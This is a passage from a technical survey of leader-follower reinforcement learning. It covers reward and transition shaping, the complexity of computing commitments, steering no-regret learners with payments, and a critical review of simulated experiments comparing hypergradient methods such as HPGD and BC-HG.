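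A leader may be able to change both. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in the extended *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, worked out which is cheaper. Let $C_r$ be the cost of changing a reward by 1, and $C_p$ the cost per unit of total change in transition probabilities. Moving a probability $q$ from a good next state to a bad one changes two probabilities, so it costs $2C_p\,q$. It lowers the action's value by $\gamma_F\,q$ times the difference between the two states' values. Changing transitions is therefore cheaper when

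$$\gamma_F\,C_r\,\big(V(\text{good})-V(\text{bad})\big) > 2C_p.$$

With $\gamma_F=0.9$ and equal costs, the two states' values must differ by more than about 2.2.

A budget narrows the leader's choice further. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three relevant paths. The follower's favourite path earns the follower 8 and the leader 2, a second path earns them 7 and 3.5, and the leader's favourite earns them 6 and 5. The leader can only add rewards, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. With a budget of 1/2, the leader cannot change the follower's choice and earns 2. With a budget of 1, it can raise the follower's reward on the second path to 8 and earn 3.5. It needs a budget of 2 to get the follower onto its favourite path and earn 5, so a budget between 1 and 2 still earns it only 3.5.

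### When the best configuration is too hard to compute

Zhang and Parkes showed that choosing incentives under a budget is NP-hard. Ben-Porat and colleagues later proved that the problem remains NP-hard even when the follower makes only one choice, in a randomly selected state.

A slightly larger budget removes much of this difficulty. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an algorithm for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached from only one other state. It earns the leader at least as much as the best plan with budget $B$ while spending at most $(1+\alpha)B$, where $\alpha$ is now any small positive number. Its running time grows with $1/\alpha^3$, so halving the overspend takes about eight times as long. An efficient bonus leaves the follower exactly as well off as with no bonus, since anything more would be wasted. The follower's value in each state is therefore known in advance,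 which lets the algorithm plan backwards from the end of the tree. A second algorithm, also with a small overspend, handles environments with no randomness and a fixed number of steps.

For a leader that acts in the environment, the difficulty of finding the best strategy to commit to depends on whether the game has several steps. In a one-round game, the leader can solve a linear program for each follower action to find the best mixture of leader actions to which that action is a best response, then pick the best of the results. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) lists commitment in one-round games as tractable. In a Markov game, the follower has a separate policy for every combination of choices across states, so there are far too many policies to check one at a time.

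Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues studied this case in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* ("stochastic game" is another name for a Markov game). According to *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022), they proved that finding the exact best commitment is NP-hard when the game has no final round and the leader may randomise at each stage. They also found an efficient approximate method for a leader that can signal to the follower during the game. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) studied leaders that can promise outcome-dependent payments, and found that some versions of the problem are NP-hard and others tractable. If the leader can also commit to signals based on its own action, an efficient method exists for any number of players.

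### When near-ties hide the best choice

A leader with unlimited computing power may still lack data. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) considers a leader that estimates both players' rewards from noisy samples. It proves that, for any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player in which the leader loses at least half of the possible reward range with probability at least one third.

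The proof uses a pair of almost identical games. In both, the leader can play safe and earn 0.5, or take a risk and earn 1 if the follower answers with $b_1$ and 0 if it answers with $b_2$. The follower's average reward is $(1+\delta)/2$ for one answer and $(1-\delta)/2$ for the other, and the games differ only in which answer is better. The leader should take the risk in only one of the games, and the wrong choice in either game earns it 0.5 less than the right one. Distinguishing the games takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ samples. For a leader with 10,000 samples, Bai and colleagues set $\delta\approx0.0027$, so the follower's two averages are about 0.5014 and 0.4986. A leader with more samples can distinguish these two games, but not a pair with a small enough $\delta$.

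What the leader can learn is its payoff when the follower is slightly imprecise. Let $\phi_\varepsilon(a)$ be the leader's worst payoff from action $a$ over all follower responses within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Bai and colleagues define the gap

$$\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon=\max_a\phi_0(a)-\max_a\phi_\varepsilon(a),$$

and show that the leader can come within $\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ of its best payoff with about $AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions. No method can do substantially better in general. If the follower's best response always beats the runner-up by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap is zero and the near-tie causes no loss.

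The result applies to leaders that must predict the follower's response from estimated rewards. A leader that can watch a perfectly rational follower respond needs only one observation per action. But a follower that learns from noisy rewards has the same trouble telling its two options apart, so the leader cannot be sure that the response it sees will last. The loss also depends on the follower always choosing its better option. A Boltzmann follower with $\beta=0.1$ would choose between the two options almost evenly in both games, so the leader would lose less than 0.01 from its mistake.

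Bai and colleagues extended the method to a leader whose choice determines the follower's whole MDP, a setting close to the warehouse one. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes needed grows with the fifth power of episode length and the square of the number of states, so doubling both the length and the number of states multiplies the episodes needed by 128. The follower must also explore its MDP with a prescribed algorithm, which the decentralised setting rules out.

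### Followers that never finish learning

The limits so far apply when the leader's payoff depends on the follower's final policy. If the follower keeps learning while both sides collect rewards, its learning rule affects how much the leader can earn.

Suppose the two players repeat a one-round game $T$ times, with the leader playing $a_t$ and the follower $b_t$ in round $t$. The follower's *regret* is the reward it lost by not playing the best single action throughout:

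$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_F(a_t,b)-u_F(a_t,b_t)\big),$$

where $u_F$ is the follower's reward in one round. A *no-regret* learner keeps this growing more slowly than $T$ whatever the leader does, so its average regret per round goes to zero. *Swap regret* compares the follower's choices with more alternatives. It allows any rule $\sigma$ that replaces each action with another, such as "whenever you played left, play right instead":

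$$\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_F(a_t,\sigma(b_t))-u_F(a_t,b_t)\big).$$

A learner with no swap regret also has no regret, but the reverse can fail.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compared the leader's earnings with its *commitment value* $V$, the most it can earn per round by committing to a mixture of actions when the follower best responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. They proved that the leader can earn as close to $V$ per round as it likes against any no-regret learner, provided that the follower has no redundant action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

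The leader does this by moving slightly away from the tie, so that the desired response is best by a clear margin. Each other response then costs the follower at least that margin, and its limited regret limits how often it can make such mistakes. In the small commitment game, where $V=3.5$, a leader that plays its first action with probability $p$ below one half earns $3+p$ when the follower responds as desired and $1+p$ otherwise. The follower's margin is $1-2p$. If its regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the leader's average payoff is at least

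$$3+p-\frac{2}{(1-2p)\sqrt{T}}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds the best choice is $p=0.4$, which guarantees 3.30. Over a million rounds, $p\approx0.47$ guarantees 3.44. Rakhsha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to MDPs. Their bound on the number of steps in which the follower departs from the target policy is proportional to the follower's regret divided by $\varepsilon$.

### Earning more than the commitment value

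The leader can sometimes earn more than $V$. Deng and colleagues proved this for *mean-based* learners, which almost always play an action whose total reward so far is close to the highest. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of an action exponentially with its past reward. Their example has three follower actions (the leader's reward comes first in each cell):

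| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.01 stands for a small positive number. The leader's commitment value is 0. The leader wants to play Bottom while the follower plays Right, but the follower prefers Mid if the leader plays Bottom more than half the time. If the leader plays Bottom at most half the time, no response by the follower earns the leader more than 0 on average.

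Now let the leader play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The follower keeps these running totals of what each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Follower plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 506 | −1 | −494 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |

In the first half, the follower plays Left and the leader earns nothing. In the second half, Left soon loses its small lead, while Mid takes all 500 rounds to recover from its bad start. The follower therefore plays Right almost to the end, and the leader earns 2 per round, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

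The follower has almost no regret, because it earns about 0 in total and would have earned about the same by always playing Mid or always playing Right. But its swap regret is nearly 500, because it would have earned 1 more in each round where it played Right if it had played Mid instead.

A no-swap-regret learner would not make this mistake, and it also limits the leader to about $V$ in every other game. The proof groups the rounds by the follower's action. In the rounds where the follower played $b$, the leader played some mixture of actions, and because the follower has no swap regret, $b$ was close to a best response to that mixture. The leader's average payoff in those rounds therefore cannot exceed $V$ by more than a vanishing amount. Since this holds for every $b$, it also holds for the whole game.

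Deng and colleagues found two other cases where $V$ is the most the leader can obtain. In one, the players' rewards always add up to the same number. In the other, the follower has only two actions, so having no regret implies having no swap regret. The small commitment game falls under the second case, so no strategy earns the leader more than 3.5 there in the long run. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise reports that learners with only vanishing regret tend to be manipulable, while those with vanishing swap regret are not.

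A follower that is protected against exploitation can be easier to learn about than one that is not. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which a leader that does not know the follower's rewards needs exponentially many rounds to find its best commitment against a particular mean-based learner. A mean-based follower reveals its best response to a leader action only after that action dominates the history of play, so each new observation requires the history to grow by a constant factor. If that factor is two, 20 observations take about a million rounds. In the same games, a polynomial number of rounds is enough against a no-swap-regret learner, which is protected against exploitation.

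A leader may never find its best commitment if it knows only that the follower is a no-regret learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a leader that has narrowed the follower's rewards down to two candidates. It proves that for every leader algorithm, some no-regret learner causes a loss proportional to $T$ under one of the two. Yu and Chen show in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* that a follower with extra information can also distort the leader's reward signals for its own benefit.

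### Anticipating the next update

A leader using the hypergradient would miss the profit in the three-action game, because the hypergradient is based on where the follower will end up and the profit comes before the follower has adapted. A follower that had fully adapted to Bottom would play Mid, and the leader would earn −2.

*Opponent shaping* is the name for methods that take this period into account. The best-known one is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. If $y$ holds the other agent's policy parameters and $\eta$ is its step size, the LOLA agent chooses $\theta$ to improve

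$$J_L\big(\theta,\; y+\eta\,\nabla_y J_F(\theta,y)\big).$$

A leader can evaluate its payoff after the follower's next gradient step and differentiate through that step. This requires a model of the follower's update rule, including the step size, whereas a leader that uses the hypergradient only needs the follower to reach its best response.

A leader that looks only one step ahead can underestimate its influence. In the two-action example with $\beta=0.1$ and no subsidy, the true influence term is 1.05, just enough to justify paying. If the follower adjusts its log-odds of choosing B by gradient steps with $\eta=1$, a leader that counts only the next step estimates an influence of $\eta P^2(1-P)^2\approx0.011$, about a hundredth of the final effect, and so pays nothing. Lu and colleagues addressed the short horizon in 2022 with *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their agent treats each episode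 as one step in a longer game and learns by trial and error how its behaviour affects the other agent's later policies.

Deng and colleagues describe the leader's full problem against a mean-based learner as choosing the most profitable path for a point whose coordinates are the follower's running totals. Each leader action moves the point in a known direction, and the follower's response depends on which coordinate is largest. They leave open whether the best path is computable, even with this complete description of the follower.

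If both agents learn, neither faces a fixed environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that an agent can treat the others as part of an ordinary MDP while their policies are fixed, but not while they are learning.

### What payments add

Some leaders can also influence their followers by paying them as they learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) studied a leader, called a mediator, that watches several no-regret learners play a game repeatedly. The mediator can pay the players after each round but cannot fine them. It wants them to settle on a particular equilibrium, an outcome where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

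No fixed total budget is enough to steer a no-regret learner once the game is long enough. A learner whose regret over $T$ rounds may grow like $\sqrt{T}$ can forgo a total payoff of 100 over 10,000 rounds and still count as no-regret. But the total budget can grow more slowly than $T$, so the average payment per round can go to zero.

In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare always earns 0.5. Stag earns 1 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and learners may settle on hare. Suppose the mediator pays 0.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone, plus a small bonus $x$ to anyone who hunts stag. Stag is now better by at least $x$ whatever the other hunter does, so both learn to choose it. Once they do, nobody hunts stag alone, and the mediator pays only the bonuses.

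A smaller bonus $x$ saves money but gives the learners less reason to switch. If their regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the share of rounds in which they choose hare is at most of order $1/(x\sqrt{T})$. Setting $x=T^{-1/4}$ makes this share and the average payment of order $T^{-1/4}$, the rate that Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove for one-round games. Ignoring constants, it takes 10,000 rounds to bring both down to 0.1.

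Steering is harder in games with several steps if the mediator sees only what happened and not what the players would have done in situations that did not arise. The mediator may then have to make a payment meant to protect a player against another's mistake even when everyone behaves as desired. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that steering is impossible in general if the largest payment per round stays constant as the number of rounds $T$ grows. If that maximum can grow like $T^{1/8}$, steering works, but the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink only like $T^{-1/8}$. Reducing them to 0.1 then takes 100 million rounds instead of 10,000.

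All of these targets are equilibria of the original game. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti et al., 2025) considers targets that need not be equilibria, in a two-player investment game where a mediator knows more than the players about whether investing will be profitable. It shows that for some targets, a constant payment per round is necessary, and payments whose average per round shrinks to zero fail even if the mediator also advises the players. The two-action example shows why, since the follower loses 0.2 every time it takes B, and a leader that can only pay must therefore keep paying at least 0.2 per round.

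A leader that can take rewards away as well as add them may be able to maintain its influence without continuing to give rewards. The robot that goes round the picking area never incurs the penalty, so the penalty works indefinitely without the leader having to add or remove any reward.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that a mediator that doesn't know the players' preferences can learn them, compute the equilibrium that is best for itself and steer the players towards it, while seeing only the outcome of each round. The mediator uses payments and observed outcomes to narrow down, by repeated halving, how much a player prefers one option to another. Measuring these preferences to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is close to the best possible. The distance from the target then shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$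 and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. This answers a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open for games with several steps.

The result is consistent with the impossibility in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, where the leader can only act in the game and the follower may be any no-regret learner. Yorulmaz and Başar let the mediator make payments and recommendations, and they also assume more about how the players learn. The mediator attaches a label, or *context*, to each round, and every player must learn separately under each label and have no regret within it. A learner that pools its experience across labels may have no regret overall and still not meet the theorem's assumptions.

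## Simulated tests with a learner whose goals are known

A leader with limited data may still estimate the influence term too poorly to be useful. Two groups have examined this in simulations where the leader knows the followers' rewards. Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid and in a model of taxation. Kudo and colleagues tested BC-HG on a modified version of the same grid, in a simulated building and in two games.

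### Four Rooms

Four Rooms is a grid of 104 cells divided into rooms. The follower starts in a fixed cell and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal cell, which ends the episode. It can move in four directions, but a third of the time a random move replaces the chosen one. Its discount factor is 0.99, so arriving one step later reduces its discounted return by at most 0.01.

The leader earns 1 whenever the follower passes through one marked cell. It can attach penalties to cells, up to a total of 0.2. Each time the follower reaches the goal, the leader loses an amount proportional to the penalties in place, with a multiplier called the *cost weight*. Although the 0.2 limit is small compared with the follower's reward of 1, a penalty of that size on a single cell that the short route has to cross makes a detour of about 22 steps worthwhile, because $0.99^{22}\approx0.8$.

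The configuration consists of 105 numbers, one for each cell and one for the part of the budget that the leader leaves unspent. A softmax formula turns them into shares of the budget:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

This keeps the total within 0.2, but it also makes withdrawn penalties hard to restore. A share changes with its own $\theta_i$ at the rate $\text{share}_i(1-\text{share}_i)$, which is close to zero when almost all of the budget is unused. Setting no penalties is also a local optimum in some versions of the task, because small penalties leave the leader worse off without changing the follower's route.

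In the original version, each episode has one of two goals, chosen at random. The shortest path to one goal already runs through the room with the marked cell, so small penalties are enough to make the follower cross that cell. When the follower has the other goal, the leader has to block its shortest path completely to make it cross the cell.

Thoma and colleagues compared HPGD with two other methods. Chen and colleagues' Adaptive Model Design (AMD) calculates the hypergradient exactly, using full knowledge of the MDP. A *zero-order* method shifts all the settings slightly in a random direction, lets the follower learn again and compares the leader's two payoffs. It needs no information about the follower's reward or policy, but each update takes two rounds of follower learning instead of one. HPGD sampled 10,000 steps of the environment for each gradient estimate. The table shows the leader's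 average score over ten random seeds (higher is better).

| Entropy weight β | Cost weight | HPGD | AMD | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
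| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

HPGD clearly beat AMD in two of the nine settings, tied in two and lost in five. Thoma and colleagues illustrate the method with the setting in the first row, which they acknowledge choosing to show that HPGD can escape local optima. There, HPGD found a better solution after about 5,000 updates. It used the whole budget and closed the short route to the more difficult goal. AMD and the zero-order method used only 38% and 26% of the budget, and steered the follower only when it was heading for the easier goal.

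AMD got stuck at a poor local optimum even though it had the exact hypergradient, as the leader did in the two-action example with $\beta=0.05$. Thoma and colleagues credit HPGD's success to the noise in its estimates, which can push a leader out of such an optimum, but the noise may not do this reliably. The standard error of HPGD's score is 0.088 in the first row, at least eight times as large as in any other row, which would fit a few of the ten runs having stayed at the poor solution. At $\beta=0.005$, where the follower responds more gradually, AMD did better than HPGD at every cost weight.

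The zero-order method came within 0.1 of HPGD in seven of the nine settings. Its experiments took 2 hours in total, compared with 17 for HPGD and 40 for AMD. This is the most useful result in the table for a leader that can only observe its own payoff. However, the zero-order method fell far behind in the other two settings, where escaping a local optimum mattered most.

### Taxes on simulated households

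Thoma and colleagues also simulated their example of a government that taxes households. In each period a household chooses its working hours $n_t$ and its consumption $c_{i,t}$ of three goods, and its wealth $s_t$ changes according to

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+(1-x)\,w\,n_t-\sum_i c_{i,t}+\epsilon_t,$$

where $x$ is the income tax, $w$ the wage and $\epsilon_t$ random noise. Each good has its own value-added tax. Half the households mainly want the first good and half mainly want the second, and on average the second is the most popular and the third the least. The government's payoff rises with consumption and tax revenue and falls when households are in debt. The households learn with a neural network, so they reach their best responses only approximately.

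HPGD raised the government's payoff by about 25% within 1,000 updates. The zero-order method reached the same level more slowly. HPGD also set a low tax on the popular second good and a high one on the third, which the zero-order method failed to do. HPGD's rates look more sensible, but both methods ended with the same payoff, so how the tax is spread over the goods can't matter much to this government.

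One of the value-added taxes ended at 1.9. Thoma and colleagues give the highest permitted rate as 3 in the main text and as 2 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the limit may have kept this tax from going higher. They also give two values for the entropy weight, 0.2 and 0.3, but this discrepancy matters less because runs at 0.1 and 0.3 had similar results.

### The same grid with one goal

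Kudo and colleagues kept the grid and the budget but removed one of the two goals, and the older methods did worse. They explain that with two goals, the follower often takes different actions in the same cell, depending on where it is heading. HPGD without an oracle relies on this variety, so the second goal had hidden a weakness of the older methods.

The follower's only remaining source of variety is its entropy bonus, and Kudo and colleagues tested the same three values of $\beta$ as before. Suppose two moves differ in value by 0.005, which is half the largest loss a one-step delay can cause. At $\beta=0.005$, the follower favors the better move by 2.7 to 1. At $\beta=0.001$, the odds are about 150 to 1, and a small batch of data will rarely contain the worse move. The main comparison used a batch size of 100, a cost weight of 5 and ten random seeds.

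BC-HG did better than all the other methods at each value of $\beta$. HPGD without an oracle got worse as $\beta$ fell, and at $\beta = 0.001$ it ended with no penalties and no visits to the marked cell, so the leader earned nothing. Because it estimated the influence term poorly, its updates depended mainly on the direct term, which in this task includes only the reward the leader loses by imposing penalties. BC-HG does better because it can use records of the follower's current route alone to estimate the effect of penalising that route.

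The naive gradient also ended with no penalties, as it must when the direct term contains only their cost. SoBiRL did too, for a reason specific to this grid. The version that Kudo and colleagues ran takes the change in each action's immediate reward and subtracts the average change over all actions in the same cell. In Four Rooms a penalty depends on the cell and not on the action, so this difference is always zero and SoBiRL reduces to the naive gradient. Its failure here therefore doesn't show how it would perform on tasks where penalties depend on the action.

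That leaves HPGD as the only real competitor, and Kudo and colleagues ran three versions of it. The first estimates the leader's values by averaging recorded payoffs, as in the published code. The second uses the same kind of critic as BC-HG and also centres the leader's value. Its only difference from BC-HG is that it centres the follower's gradient as well, so BC-HG's lead over it is the best evidence in the study that the covariance identity itself helps. The third has an oracle that supplies extra trajectories of size 10,000 at each update, a hundred times the batch size. It did not decline in the same way at small $\beta$, which supports the explanation that the other two versions failed because their data lacked variety.

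Removing the second goal makes this a test of the weakness BC-HG was designed to fix. The test is reasonable, since a warehouse robot may well have one task and little randomness. But the result does not apply to a leader whose followers have many different goals, which is the case Thoma and colleagues designed HPGD for. Kudo and colleagues also did not run AMD or the zero-order method, so the one-goal results cannot show whether BC-HG would beat a leader that tries small changes and compares its payoffs.

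### A building with four zones

In the grid the leader changes only rewards. The building task of Kudo and colleagues lets it change transitions instead. The building has four zones, and the state records how far each one is from its target temperature. The follower runs two heating and cooling units with a linear quadratic regulator. The leader sets eight numbers between 0 and 1: the insulation $u_i$ of each zone and the airflow $v_i$ through each of four vents between neighbouring zones. With the units off and no random disturbance, the first zone's deviation changes as follows:

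$$s_1'=s_1+0.04(1-u_1)s_1+0.05\,v_1(s_2-s_1)+0.05\,v_4(s_4-s_1).$$

If this zone is 2 degrees too warm and its neighbours are on target, the deviation grows to 2.08 degrees in one step without insulation or airflow. Full insulation holds it at 2 degrees. Opening both vents instead of insulating lowers it to 1.88 degrees but warms the neighbours.

The two agents have related but different objectives. The follower aims to keep every zone near its target, with a weight of only 0.01 on the units' squared effort. The leader's objective puts a weight of 0.5 on squared effort and also penalizes insulation, airflow and differences between the zones' deviations. The first unit acts six times as strongly on the second zone as on the first zone, so changes to the building can do things that the regulator cannot do efficiently.

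BC-HG reached the highest payoff, about −200, in the fewest updates at two of the three learning rates tried. At the third and smallest rate, no method improved much. The naive gradient improved steadily but more slowly. It did better here than on the grid because insulation and airflow help the leader directly, even if the regulator does not change its behaviour. Both versions of HPGD improved slowly or got worse. At the largest learning rate, they mainly cut spending on the building and failed to stabilise the temperatures.

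Kudo and colleagues attribute HPGD's trouble to its neural network, which has to learn a separate output for each of the eight settings, and conclude that BC-HG scales better to many settings. The explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the number of settings in the building task, so they did not measure how either method's performance changes as that number grows. The network also started from scratch at every update and trained for only 5,000 steps, so it may have had too little training.

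In another of the paper's figures, 10,000 randomly drawn configurations have payoffs from roughly −600 to −150, so some of them scored higher than BC-HG's final −200. Luck may partly explain this, because each run starts from random temperatures, but it is still unclear how close BC-HG came to the best configuration. The learning curves also leave out the highest and lowest of the ten runs at each update, which makes all the methods look more consistent than they were.

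### A game with three states

The clearest demonstration of the influence term is a small Markov game with three states, S, A and B, in which the leader acts alongside the follower. At S, the follower chooses between going to A and going to B. The leader wants it to go to A, because the leader's only reward is the 1 it gets for that move. The leader's own actions matter only at A, where it plays action 0 with probability $p$ and action 1 otherwise.

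- Going from S to A earns the follower 1. If the leader then plays 0, the follower can continue to B and earn 2 more before returning to S, which takes three steps in all. If the leader plays 1, the follower goes straight back to S and loses 1, which takes two steps in all.
- Going from S to B also earns the follower 1, and it then returns to S for nothing. This takes two steps.

Kudo and colleagues are inconsistent about the reward for moving from A to B. It is 2 in their text, but 1 in their diagram of the game. Their results show which is right. Ignoring discounting and the entropy bonus, a follower that always goes to A earns $1+2p-(1-p)=3p$ on a round trip that takes $2+p$ steps on average. A follower that always goes to B earns 1 in two steps. It is indifferent when

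$$\frac{3p}{2+p}=\frac12,\qquad\text{that is, when } p=0.4.$$

With a reward of 1 from A to B, the same calculation gives $2p/(2+p)=1/2$, so $p=2/3$. In the experiment, the follower was close to indifferent when the leader played 0 about 40% of the time, and it almost always went to A when that share was 53%. Only a reward of 2 fits both observations.

The leader has to weigh two effects. Playing 1 gets the follower back to S one step sooner, where the leader can earn again. But if it plays 1 too often, the follower stops coming to A. If the follower goes to A with probability $q$, the average round trip takes $2+qp$ steps and earns the leader $q$, so the leader's reward per step is

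$$\frac{q}{2+qp}.$$

For fixed $q$ this always rises as $p$ falls, so the naive gradient always lowers $p$. Leaders that used it ended with $p$ near 0.4, and the follower went to A only 47% of the time. BC-HG kept $p$ near 0.53, and the follower went to A almost every time. The table compares these outcomes with two simple alternatives.

| Leader's policy | $p$ | Follower goes to A | Leader's reward per step | Follower's reward per step |
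|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | 0.40 | 47% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| BC-HG | 0.53 | almost always | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Always play 0 | 1.00 | almost always | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Just above indifference, with a strict follower | 0.40 | always | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The naive leader earned about half as much as BC-HG, and less than it would have earned by always playing 0, which requires no learning. The follower was also better off under BC-HG.

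Near the naive leader's final policy, the influence term of the hypergradient is much larger than the direct term. At $p=0.4$ and $q=0.47$, the direct term for the reward per step is about $-0.05$. With the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.05, the influence term is roughly $+4.6$, so the leader should raise $p$ sharply. The naive gradient shrinks as the follower stops visiting A, because the leader's actions matter only there. This probably explains why $p$ stayed near 0.4 instead of falling to zero.

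If the calculation includes the follower's entropy bonus, the leader's best $p$ is about 0.5, where it earns just under 0.40 per step. BC-HG therefore ended very close to the optimum, but it probably started close to it too. A newly initialised neural network usually plays two actions about equally often, and Kudo and colleagues note that the baselines started from relatively favourable policies before getting worse. The experiment is good evidence that the naive gradient moves a leader away from a good policy and that BC-HG does not. It is weaker evidence on whether BC-HG could find a good policy from a distant start.

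### Solving each state separately

The game also included Bi-AC, a method designed to help agents coordinate, from *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). In each state, the leader picks the action that is best for it there, given the follower's reply. When the agents have similar interests, this can lead to a better outcome than methods that treat them as equals. Zhang and colleagues tested it on small one-round games and a simulated motorway merge, where it did well.

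The three-state game is harder for this approach because the leader's action at A matters mainly through its effect on what the follower does earlier, at S. At A itself, the leader has no reason to play 0 as long as returning to S is worth something, because playing 1 gets there sooner. But if the leader always plays 1, the follower avoids A and the leader earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can settle on something other than a solution, because its state-by-state condition is necessary but not sufficient. For a leader that commits to a policy in advance, the condition is not even necessary. In this game, the best policy that plays a single action at A is to always play 0, and it violates the condition.

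Kudo and colleagues tested an adapted version of Bi-AC, which ended with results similar to the naive gradient's. The original algorithm trains both agents together. To adapt it to the decentralised setting, they gave it the follower's best response and updated the leader's policy with the direct term alone. Like the naive gradient, this version had no influence term, so its result is closer to a second test of the naive gradient than to a fair test of Bi-AC.

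### A game with continuous states

In Kudo and colleagues' last test, the state consists of two continuous numbers. The follower tries to bring both to zero with little effort, while the leader earns a reward when the state is near $(-0.8, 0)$. The leader's policy has only two parameters. Over 20 random seeds, the leader earned more on average with BC-HG than with the naive gradient, but its payoff with BC-HG varied widely.

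Kudo and colleagues found that the policies with higher average payoffs also had more variable payoffs. This may be because an error of just 0.01 in the second number cuts the leader's reward by about 39%, and the follower's random choices can easily cause an error of that size. A leader that steers the state to the target may therefore earn a lot in one run and little in the next.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

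The tasks in the tests by Kudo and colleagues are small. The largest has 104 states and a leader that sets 105 numbers, and the other leaders control at most eight settings. Other work on bi-level reinforcement learning has moved to larger problems. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* tests AHO on simulated walking and running robots, with 500,000 environment steps and five random seeds. But AHO trains the follower itself, so those tests do not show that a leader could steer an independent learner on problems of that size.

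Kudo and colleagues also gave their leaders an ideal follower. In every task they computed the follower's best response directly, either by repeated calculation over all states or by solving the regulator's matrix equation. The leader knew the follower's policy, values and entropy weight. The experiments therefore test how well a leader can estimate the hypergradient from limited records of a fully trained follower. They do not test what happens if the follower has learned badly, uses a different $\beta$ from the one the leader assumes or does not follow the Boltzmann formula. The households in the tax test are less ideal, but that test did not include BC-HG.

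Each research group ran the competing methods itself. This is normal, but a method's developers usually know best how to make it work, and several of the competing methods were adapted. Thoma and colleagues had to modify AMD because its original version assumes a single task. Kudo and colleagues adapted Bi-AC more heavily and tested HPGD on a version of the grid that suits it less well.

Both groups also chose each method's settings by its performance on the task, and Kudo and colleagues state that they used the average over the ten seeds. If a method's reported score comes from the same seeds, it is somewhat too high, and this bias tends to grow with the number of combinations tried. On the grid, methods with a learned critic were tuned over 24 combinations of learning rates, and the others over four. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain BC-HG's lead, because HPGD with the same critic was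 also tuned over 24 combinations and still did worse. In the three-state game, BC-HG did well at nearly all the settings tried, while the baselines were sensitive to them.

Even a well-estimated hypergradient can lead to a poor solution. Kusaka and colleagues report that when small changes in the state caused large changes in reward, a leader with full knowledge of the follower's reward got stuck in local optima. The results for AMD on the original grid also suggest this.

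The number of updates is a more practical obstacle. The grid experiments ran for 10,000 updates, and the follower learned a new best response before each one. If a real robot needed a day to adapt to each change, the experiment would take about 27 years. The building experiment ran for 2,000 updates, each with different insulation. A leader could realistically make this many updates only in a simulator, or with settings that are easy to change and a follower that adapts quickly.

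A simulator would also remove part of BC-HG's advantage, because a leader that can restart the simulation from any state has the oracle that HPGD needs. BC-HG's advantage is therefore greatest when the leader has to learn from a real follower, but such a leader can make far fewer updates than these experiments used.

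## Theory and simulated tests with a learner whose goals are hidden

A leader that changes the transitions for a black-box follower must first infer the follower's reward from its behaviour. This is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the task of finding a reward under which a given policy is optimal.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can give each state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, and replace the reward with

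$$r_\Phi(s,b)=r_F(s,b)+\gamma_F\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$$

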